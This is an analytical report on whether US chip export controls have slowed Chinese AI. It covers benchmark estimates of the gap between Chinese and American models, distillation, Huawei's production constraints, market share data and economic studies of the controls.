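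A gap in months doesn't show how much better the leading model is, because each month of delay represents a larger difference in ability when the best models improve faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service, by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

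### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. In its first evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones. CAISI considered Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the most capable Chinese model at the time, but found that it was also behind American models.

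The first of these evaluations to give a figure in months covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 was about eight months behind, at the level of GPT-5. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the statistical model assumes that:

Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

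CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then the best American model tested, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

The difference between the two models varied greatly from test to test:

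| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Math competition problems | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 appeared only about two months behind. CAISI also has an interest in the results, because it belongs to the department that administers the export controls, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

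CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in hacking. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's non-public programming test GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

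CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly assessed Kimi K3, which was released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking and did not estimate the gap in months. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

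*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, put the gap in hacking at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held, with Moonshot's October model performing about as well as an Anthropic model from June. Epoch AI's estimate is similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with the best closed models in October.

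### Why the figures differ

| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, many tests | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four subjects | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
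| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, many tests | About 3 months |

The measured gap probably depends most on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, or accidentally on the questions themselves, and they can choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 tests in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, on 12.

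The gap also depends on the skill being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, a skill that has little to do with hacking or mathematics. Any single figure for the overall gap depends on how many tests of each kind the index includes.

The gap between open and closed models is also slightly different from the gap between China and the United States. The two are usually similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But Raschka's three months leaves out closed Chinese models, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen-Max series, so China's best model could be closer to the American ones than his figure suggests. He also found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy Nvidia chips without restriction, so a developer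 can be six months behind for reasons other than export controls.

By contrast, counting unreleased American models could widen the gap. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Counting from the announcement would add about four months to any gap measured against o3. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and outsiders cannot compare them with the American ones.

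### What else could explain a small gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. It then examines how companies with so much less could stay within months of the leaders. A technique helps explain this only if it benefits them more than their richer rivals. If both sides become twice as efficient, the richer company still has ten times the effective computing power.

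Distillation is a technique that does help the side with less computing power more. A developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. By comparison, about 4 billion are enough to pass on many of the reasoning skills of DeepSeek's R1 to another model.

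Distillation can pass on much of a stronger model's ability, but not all of it. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition. After training on R1's answers, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6%, and one with 7 billion solved 55.5%. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model with several times less computing power, which would reduce a tenfold disadvantage but not eliminate it. Distilled models may also do better on familiar tests than on new tasks. To build strong reasoning skills, developers still need to do a lot of trial-and-error training of their own.

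When a Chinese developer distills an American model, it trains its own model on data generated by the American company's chips, so its model depends less on the chips it has itself. Chip controls cannot prevent distillation because the developer doesn't import or rent those American-held chips. American companies could do more to prevent it by watching for suspicious customers or keeping their best models private.

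Published research and rumors also help followers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But American companies read Chinese papers too. And a follower that learns of a new method on the day a rival releases its model may still need three months to train a model with it.

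Epoch AI doubts that talent gives Chinese companies an advantage. DeepSeek's researchers have produced important ideas, but junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions also stay there.

Algorithmic progress has greatly reduced the computation needed to reach any given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 21 trillion trillion operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about a fifth as many and scored 145 on the index, compared with about 126 for the original GPT-4. This explains how a company with few chips could pass the best model of 2023, but not why Chinese companies are close to today's best model, since American developers also have better algorithms now.

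China's open releases may spread such improvements faster. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, credits these releases with keeping Chinese developers near the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. The controls may have encouraged this spread. Jin and colleagues found that copying of public code for language models rose around major US policy announcements, far more among Chinese developers than among American ones. The increase was largest around export controls on computing power. The timing suggests a link, but model releases and other news could have contributed.

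Chinese companies still have many American chips. According to Lynskey's *LLM History Series*, DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, reportedly built up tens of thousands of A100s and H800s "before the export controls landed". That timing can't be right for the H800s, because Nvidia designed them in response to the first controls. High-Flyer could only have bought them between the 2022 and 2023 rules, or afterwards in breach of the rules.

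Chinese companies continued to buy American chips legally on a large scale. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, five times as many as Huawei reportedly made of its main AI chip. The paper also found that more than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models in its data, released from 2017 to 2024, were trained on Western hardware. The small gap in those years is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese companies would do without American chips.

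### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to compare China with an otherwise identical China that could buy any chip it wanted. Epoch AI's index doesn't allow a simpler comparison of the gap before and after the controls began in October 2022, because it starts in January 2023. Earlier data would be a poor guide anyway, because modern chatbots were only just appearing.

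The French company Mistral offers a rough comparison. It had far better legal access to Nvidia's chips than Chinese companies did, but its Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, while a Qwen model that Alibaba had released a week earlier scored 139. Good access to chips is clearly not enough to put a company ahead. But Mistral had much less money than Alibaba, so the comparison doesn't show what Alibaba could have done with better chips.

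Lack of money would limit some Chinese developers even without export controls. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Companies such as Tencent and Alibaba are less constrained because they have large profits from other businesses.

Training compute per model is a more direct measure of how much the controls might matter. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 trillion trillion operations, almost 16 times its figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. DeepSeek's V3 used slightly less compute than Kimi K2 Thinking. The difference is consistent with a shortage of chips, but a company might also train a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. Some American models, such as xAI's Grok 4, used far more compute than GPT-5 but scored lower. Epoch AI finds that the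 gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically.

Release intervals are easier to observe. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates DeepSeek's V2 to May 2024 and V3 to December 2024, seven months apart. V4 followed about 16 months later. A chip shortage could have caused the delay, but so could a more ambitious design or adapting software to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek also released R1 and several updates in between, so the interval depends on which releases count as new models.

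Limits on service can reveal a shortage of chips for inference. In February 2025, DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new payments from software developers because it lacked server capacity. But R1 had just made it famous, and a sudden rise in demand can overwhelm even a company with plenty of chips. V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven CAISI tests. This suggests that DeepSeek is not badly short of chips, since a company that was might be expected to charge more. But V4's weights are public, so other companies can offer the same model, which holds its price down.

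### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen team at the time, said that serving customers used up most of its computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening".

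In May 2025, Tencent told investors that it had enough high-end chips in stock to train several more generations of models. In November, it said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. Both could be true, since training a few models takes fewer chips than running them for hundreds of millions of users and renting chips to other companies.

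The most specific claim comes from The Business Times, which reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. That implies a major release about every six months now. But by Lambert's dates, Moonshot took a year to get from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 while it could still rent chips. The claim makes more sense if it counts releases such as K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes that model as a version of K3 with further post-training. Testing the prediction will therefore require deciding in advance what counts as a major release.

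All these companies have reasons to exaggerate their shortage of chips. They can blame it for a disappointing model, and use it to persuade investors to provide more money and Beijing to approve more imports. They also have reasons to keep quiet, because customers may worry about service, and Chinese officials want to show that the country can manage without American technology. Complaining would also be a poor way to persuade Washington to relax the controls, since American supporters of the controls cite such complaints as proof that the controls work.

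Statements deserve more weight when making them could harm the company. Tencent told its shareholders that it could not spend money it had set aside, and they could check its spending in the accounts. An unnamed person's forecast about Moonshot deserves less weight because nobody would face consequences if it turned out to be wrong. Taken together, the statements are good evidence that Chinese companies want more chips than they can get, but they don't show how many months a full supply would save.

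### Two readings of a small gap

Test scores can't establish whether the controls worked, because they don't measure how large the gap would be without them. A four-month gap after four years of restrictions could mean that the controls failed and Chinese developers would be about as far behind anyway, or that the controls kept Chinese companies from catching up with American ones or overtaking them.

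The following evidence would help to separate them.

| What to look for | If the controls make little difference | If they hold China back |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers lose their rented chips | They keep up with Chinese rivals that own their chips | They fall behind those rivals |
| A Chinese developer gets many more chips | Its models improve little faster than before | It catches up quickly |
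| Chinese and American models trained with equal computing power | The Chinese models are worse, so skill or data is the main problem | The Chinese models are as good, so computing power is the main problem |

Epoch AI's data allow one comparison of the last kind. In mid-2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model from Alibaba came out within two weeks of each other. Each took just under 5 trillion trillion operations to train, and Alibaba's model scored about 145 while OpenAI's scored about 140. This suggests that Alibaba was at least as good as OpenAI at using computing power, and might have built stronger models with more of it. But this is only one pair of models, OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, and Alibaba may have learned from American models' outputs.

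The second reading seems somewhat more likely to me to be too strong than simply wrong.

The chip shortage limits what Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve. A full supply would probably have narrowed the gap, but no evidence so far shows that it would have put China ahead. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the export controls and the difficulty of quickly expanding chip production in China. It adds that companies with the best models and the most chips could increasingly use AI to speed up their own research.

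The November 2026 remote access rule offers the best chance yet to test this, because it should hurt companies that rent chips abroad more than those that own them. The rule's effect will be hard to isolate because American companies are also trying to stop distillation, which could slow the same Chinese developers. Researchers could partly separate the two effects by tracking how much computing power each developer lost and when it lost access to American models.

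## Effects on chipmakers in both countries

Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 55% in 2025 to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to the market research firm IDC. This decline is relevant to two goals of the controls, keeping China dependent on American chips and protecting American sales, and to the criticism that the controls have helped China build its own chip industry.

### Market shares

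Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China from January to June 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) takes these numbers from an IDC report that Reuters saw. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's note that also cites Reuters, puts Huawei's growth at 86% and the whole market at about 2 million chips. The 2025 figures below come from an earlier Reuters story, Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

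| Maker | Share of units, 2025 | Share of units, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 3% | 4% |

Huawei's recent growth has been slower than the 86% figure suggests. IDC put its 2025 shipments at 812,000 chips, so if it shipped about 308,000 in the first half, it shipped about 504,000 in the second. Its shipments in early 2026 were only about 13% above that second-half figure, while Nvidia's were about 30% below their late-2025 level.

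### What unit counts leave out

IDC's market shares count every chip equally, regardless of speed, so they overstate how much computing power companies with weaker chips supply. If Nvidia sold 100 B300s and Huawei sold 100 Ascend 950s, each would have half the market. But a B300's peak 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times that of an H100, and an Ascend 950's is about half that of an H100, so Nvidia would have supplied 83% of the computing power.

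In China, unit counts can also overstate Nvidia's position, because some of the chips it sells there are slower than Huawei's. IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34% share, or whether they included the B200 and B300, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia's share of computing power depends heavily on that mix. At the average speed that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's 2026 chips, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 336,000 H100s.

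| If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were | H100-equivalents | Compared with Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| H20s | 102,000 | 0.3 times |
| Graphics cards just under the 4,800 TPP limit | 206,000 | 0.6 times |
| H200s | 678,000 | 2 times |
| B300s | 1.7 million | 5 times |

They were probably mostly slower chips, since deliveries of licensed H200s were still negligible in July. IDC also counted 2.2 million Nvidia chips in China in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips worldwide that year. China can hardly have bought nearly half of those in a year when the H20 was blocked for months, so IDC's count probably includes many cheaper cards that Epoch AI excludes. If so, Huawei may have kept the lead in computing power sold in China that it gained in 2025, despite its smaller share of units.

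Chinese companies nevertheless depended more on Nvidia than either measure suggests, because they also rented the equivalent of roughly a million H100s in other countries. Figures for shipments to China do not include these chips.

### How many chips Huawei can make

In a September 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Measured by computing power, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the ends of the estimated ranges most favorable to Huawei, it would be 6%. To meet the forecast, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of the year, 62% more than IDC counted in the first half.

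Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory available for each type of chip.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei had no other source of HBM, Epoch AI estimates that its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That would be about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

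The 1% figure leaves out chips such as the 950PR that use slower memory. Huawei's 2026 output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's counting only chips with Chinese HBM, and about 2% with the 950PR included. The 1% is therefore better read as a measure of how scarce HBM is than as a forecast of everything Huawei could make without foreign memory. Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no further chips like the 950PR, but the company could change them.

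The estimate of smuggled memory is much less reliable than the rest. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, and calls it highly speculative. Smuggled memory accounts for only a small part of the total, so a large error in the estimate would not change the overall comparison much.

### Tools, yield and memory

Huawei designs its chips but relies mainly on SMIC to make them. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. It has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and creates more opportunities for error. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The process TSMC will use for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this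 twofold advantage through 2030.

The second bottleneck is yield, the share of chips that work. If defects are spread randomly over the silicon, the yield of a simple chip is:

Yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter chips would work. This probably explains why Huawei made the 950 from two pieces of about 400 square millimeters each, instead of the 910C's two pieces of about 665. At that defect density, the yield of each piece would rise from about 18% to 35%. Actual yields may fall less steeply with size because chipmakers can switch off damaged parts.

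Smaller pieces also make a slower chip. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C equals about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 about 0.5. Huawei gave up speed to make a chip that SMIC could produce in quantity, so the total computing power Huawei ships can grow more slowly than the number of chips.

Memory is the tightest constraint for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The main Chinese replacement supplier, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, had already identified memory as the bottleneck. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT would produce enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's similar estimate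 of 240,000 950DTs is not independent, because it uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's capacity.

Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM into two parts:

Gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it almost 200 times as much computing power in total. For 2028, the estimates are 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, or about 100 times in total. As CXMT expands, the memory controls will therefore limit Huawei less, and the limits on SMIC's machines will matter more. HBM production is the more useful measure of Huawei's progress at first, and the speed of each chip will be more useful later.

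Smuggling would not close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. In one deliberately extreme scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion. It would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### Chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Some of Huawei's recent growth relied on chips made in Taiwan. Epoch AI writes that Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo that October, after engineers found a TSMC-made part inside a Huawei AI chip. Others later took apart a Huawei 910C and found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. IDC counts such a chip as Chinese, although the parts that are hardest to make came from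 Taiwan and South Korea.

Foundries, which make chips for other companies, cannot easily tell who will end up with the chips. In January 2025, BIS therefore told foundries to presume that logic chips made with a 16-nanometer or more advanced process were restricted AI chips. Foundries could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS also put Sophgo on the Entity List.

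The transistor limit is a useful check because a factory can estimate a chip's transistor count from its size and manufacturing process, without trusting the customer. A piece of silicon as large as those in the 910C would exceed 30 billion transistors at a density of 45 million per square millimeter, well under half that of SMIC's best process. Because a buyer could try to combine several small chips that are each under the limit, the rule also covers the total number of transistors in the finished package.

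Huawei's switch to smaller pieces of silicon suggests that it lost much of its access to TSMC. But TSMC had already chosen to stop supplying Sophgo before the rule, so the switch does not show how much the rule further reduced that access.

### Huawei's plans through 2030

Huawei plans to double the speed of its AI chips in each of the next two generations. SMIC's manufacturing process will improve little by then, so Huawei has to put more silicon into each package. Epoch AI does not expect a Huawei chip to come close to the speed of Nvidia's B200 until the Ascend 970 arrives in late 2028, four years after the B200. On 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use for inference, Nvidia's lead per chip would grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, analyzed the companies' plans and also found that the gap would reach 17 times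 in 2027.

However, Somala and Bye noted in their summary of the study that Huawei had presented a faster schedule only a week earlier. They said Huawei aimed to make its chips seven times as fast over two generations, partly by designing them for shorter numbers. They still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind.

The chips are closer in performance per dollar. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, then per dollar the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed but no more memory speed. Huawei's next system also connects 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's fastest links join 72. However, distant chips in Huawei's system share connections, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this slows them down.

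Huawei is trying to stack layers of processing circuits, which would partly make up for SMIC's larger transistors, and plans to use the technique in its AI chips from 2030. The choice is an example of how controls can redirect research, because Chinese companies can still import most of the tools for bonding such layers. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Besi sells to many companies, so it is unclear from its accounts how much of the increase came from Huawei's suppliers. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, more advanced circuits in 2028.

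### Studies of companies and patents

Market shares and production forecasts do not isolate the effect of the controls. The best-known attempt to isolate it is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. It covers American suppliers of Chinese organizations that BIS had put on one of its lists. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examines research spending, and *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) examines patents. Long's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), an ITIF report, uses an economic model instead of observing companies.

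| Study | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | Affected American suppliers with similar exporters to China | Lower revenue, profitability and employment |
| CSIS | Chip companies affected by the 2022 controls with unaffected ones | Research spending up 68% at affected companies and 27% at others |
| *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* | Restricted fields of technology with unrestricted ones | American patent applications in China down 12–40% |
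| Long | None, since it simulates a complete break in the chip trade | American companies lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year |

Crosignani and colleagues followed companies for three years before and after BIS listed one of their Chinese customers, and compared each with others of similar size in the same industry. Affected suppliers cut ties even with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and took on fewer new customers in China. They did not offset these losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more.

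The study also measured share prices, using 250 events at 156 suppliers from 2010 to 2022. Prices fell 2.5% more than general market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total. These figures are losses in market value, which reflects what investors expected, rather than lost sales.

These results are good evidence that listing customers hurts American suppliers, but they apply less well to the AI chip controls because the sample covers many industries and ends soon after the first chip controls. In the main analysis of company accounts, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing did not cause the supplier's largest share price fall. Leaving these cases out could make the harm look greater, although they report similar but less precise results with the cases included.

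In a CSIS study, Andreas Schumacher found the opposite pattern for research. He sorted the 30 listed companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index by what their managers had told investors about the controls, then compared their research spending in the two years before and after October 2022. For the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, research spending rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies. Patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at unaffected ones.

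Schumacher himself suggests that the AI boom could explain the 68% increase after 2022, because the companies affected by the controls were the ones selling chips and equipment for AI. The comparison group did not benefit as much from the boom, so the study cannot show that research spending would have grown less without the controls. The sample also includes only companies in the index in September 2024, which could leave out any that had shrunk. The study does show that the controls did not stop the affected companies from greatly increasing their research.

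The patent study is harder to interpret because a company that expects to sell less in China has less reason to patent its inventions there, so it may file fewer Chinese patents without inventing less. The study found no significant fall in applications by Chinese inventors in China, but Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, possibly because they expected to sell less in the United States. Neither result shows whether the controls helped or hurt Chinese research on AI chips.

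### Whether lost sales fund Huawei

劉 (2026) reports in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* that Jensen Huang says American policy forces Nvidia to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. ITIF argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that sales lost this way fund better Chinese designs and reduce American research.

Selling 1.5 million chips a year at $20,000 each would bring Huawei $30 billion, though many of them probably sell for less. According to Epoch AI, new customers can also find faults in Huawei's software and show its engineers what future chips need. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have made China's push for independence more urgent and unified. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites a Financial Times report that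 Huawei had three chip factories under construction.

However, China's push for independence began long before the AI chip controls. By ITIF's own account, the central government set up chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The last increase was the largest, so the controls may have added to the effort.

Huawei also cannot make more chips this year if it lacks memory, even if it gains customers. Epoch AI finds that Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) cannot meet demand from Chinese chip designers. While this shortage lasts, an Nvidia chip sold in China mostly adds to the country's computing power rather than replacing a Huawei chip. Lost Nvidia sales could still help Huawei later by letting it charge more and giving its suppliers confidence to build factories.

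ITIF's own model offers only limited support for the idea that China gains most. In Long's simulation of a complete break, Chinese chipmakers gain $9 billion of the $77 billion that American companies lose, while South Korean chipmakers gain $21 billion and European ones $15 billion. But the model covers all kinds of chips. Huawei's share of the gains would probably be larger for AI chips alone, because other foreign suppliers could not legally replace Nvidia's best AI chips so easily.

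Supporters of the controls answer the concern about American research by arguing that Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes, so chips kept out of China go to other customers. There is some evidence of a shortage, as Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is considering less memory for its flagship chip because supplies are so tight. The argument is stronger for the H200, which buyers elsewhere also want, than for chips designed for China, such as the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold and unwanted H20s.

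The two sides agree more about manufacturing tools. ITIF opposes broad limits on chip sales but supports controls on advanced lithography machines, because it considers tools much easier to control than chips. Chip controls send customers to Huawei, while controls on tools and memory limit how many chips it can make. A study that treated the two kinds of control as one policy could find no overall effect on Huawei even if they had large, opposite effects.

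### Beijing's import limits as a test of dependence

The argument for keeping China dependent on American chips holds only if Chinese companies keep buying them when Washington allows it. But in 2026, Beijing let in only a small share of the H200s that Washington had approved, and it also promotes Chinese alternatives. In 2025, many local governments building AI data centers had implicit instructions to buy Chinese, according to Khaleej Times.

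The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis suspected China of feigning a lack of interest in the H20 to bargain for a more powerful Blackwell chip. The H200 was a partial test of this idea because it was much faster than the H20. Beijing still held back most of the shipments. It might have been waiting for Blackwell, but its behavior fits a policy of protecting Huawei at least as well.

IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 are a poor test of the H200 policy because deliveries had barely begun, but the second-half figures will be a better one. If Nvidia's share keeps falling while approved chips wait in Hong Kong, the cause will be Chinese policy more than American limits on the H200. Analysts could tell H200s from slower cards only if IDC reported sales by product.

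Beijing has not tried to end all purchases of American chips at once. If it keeps steering Chinese companies toward domestic chips for inference, American chipmakers will lose sales for inference before they lose sales for training, the use that BIS most wants to restrict.
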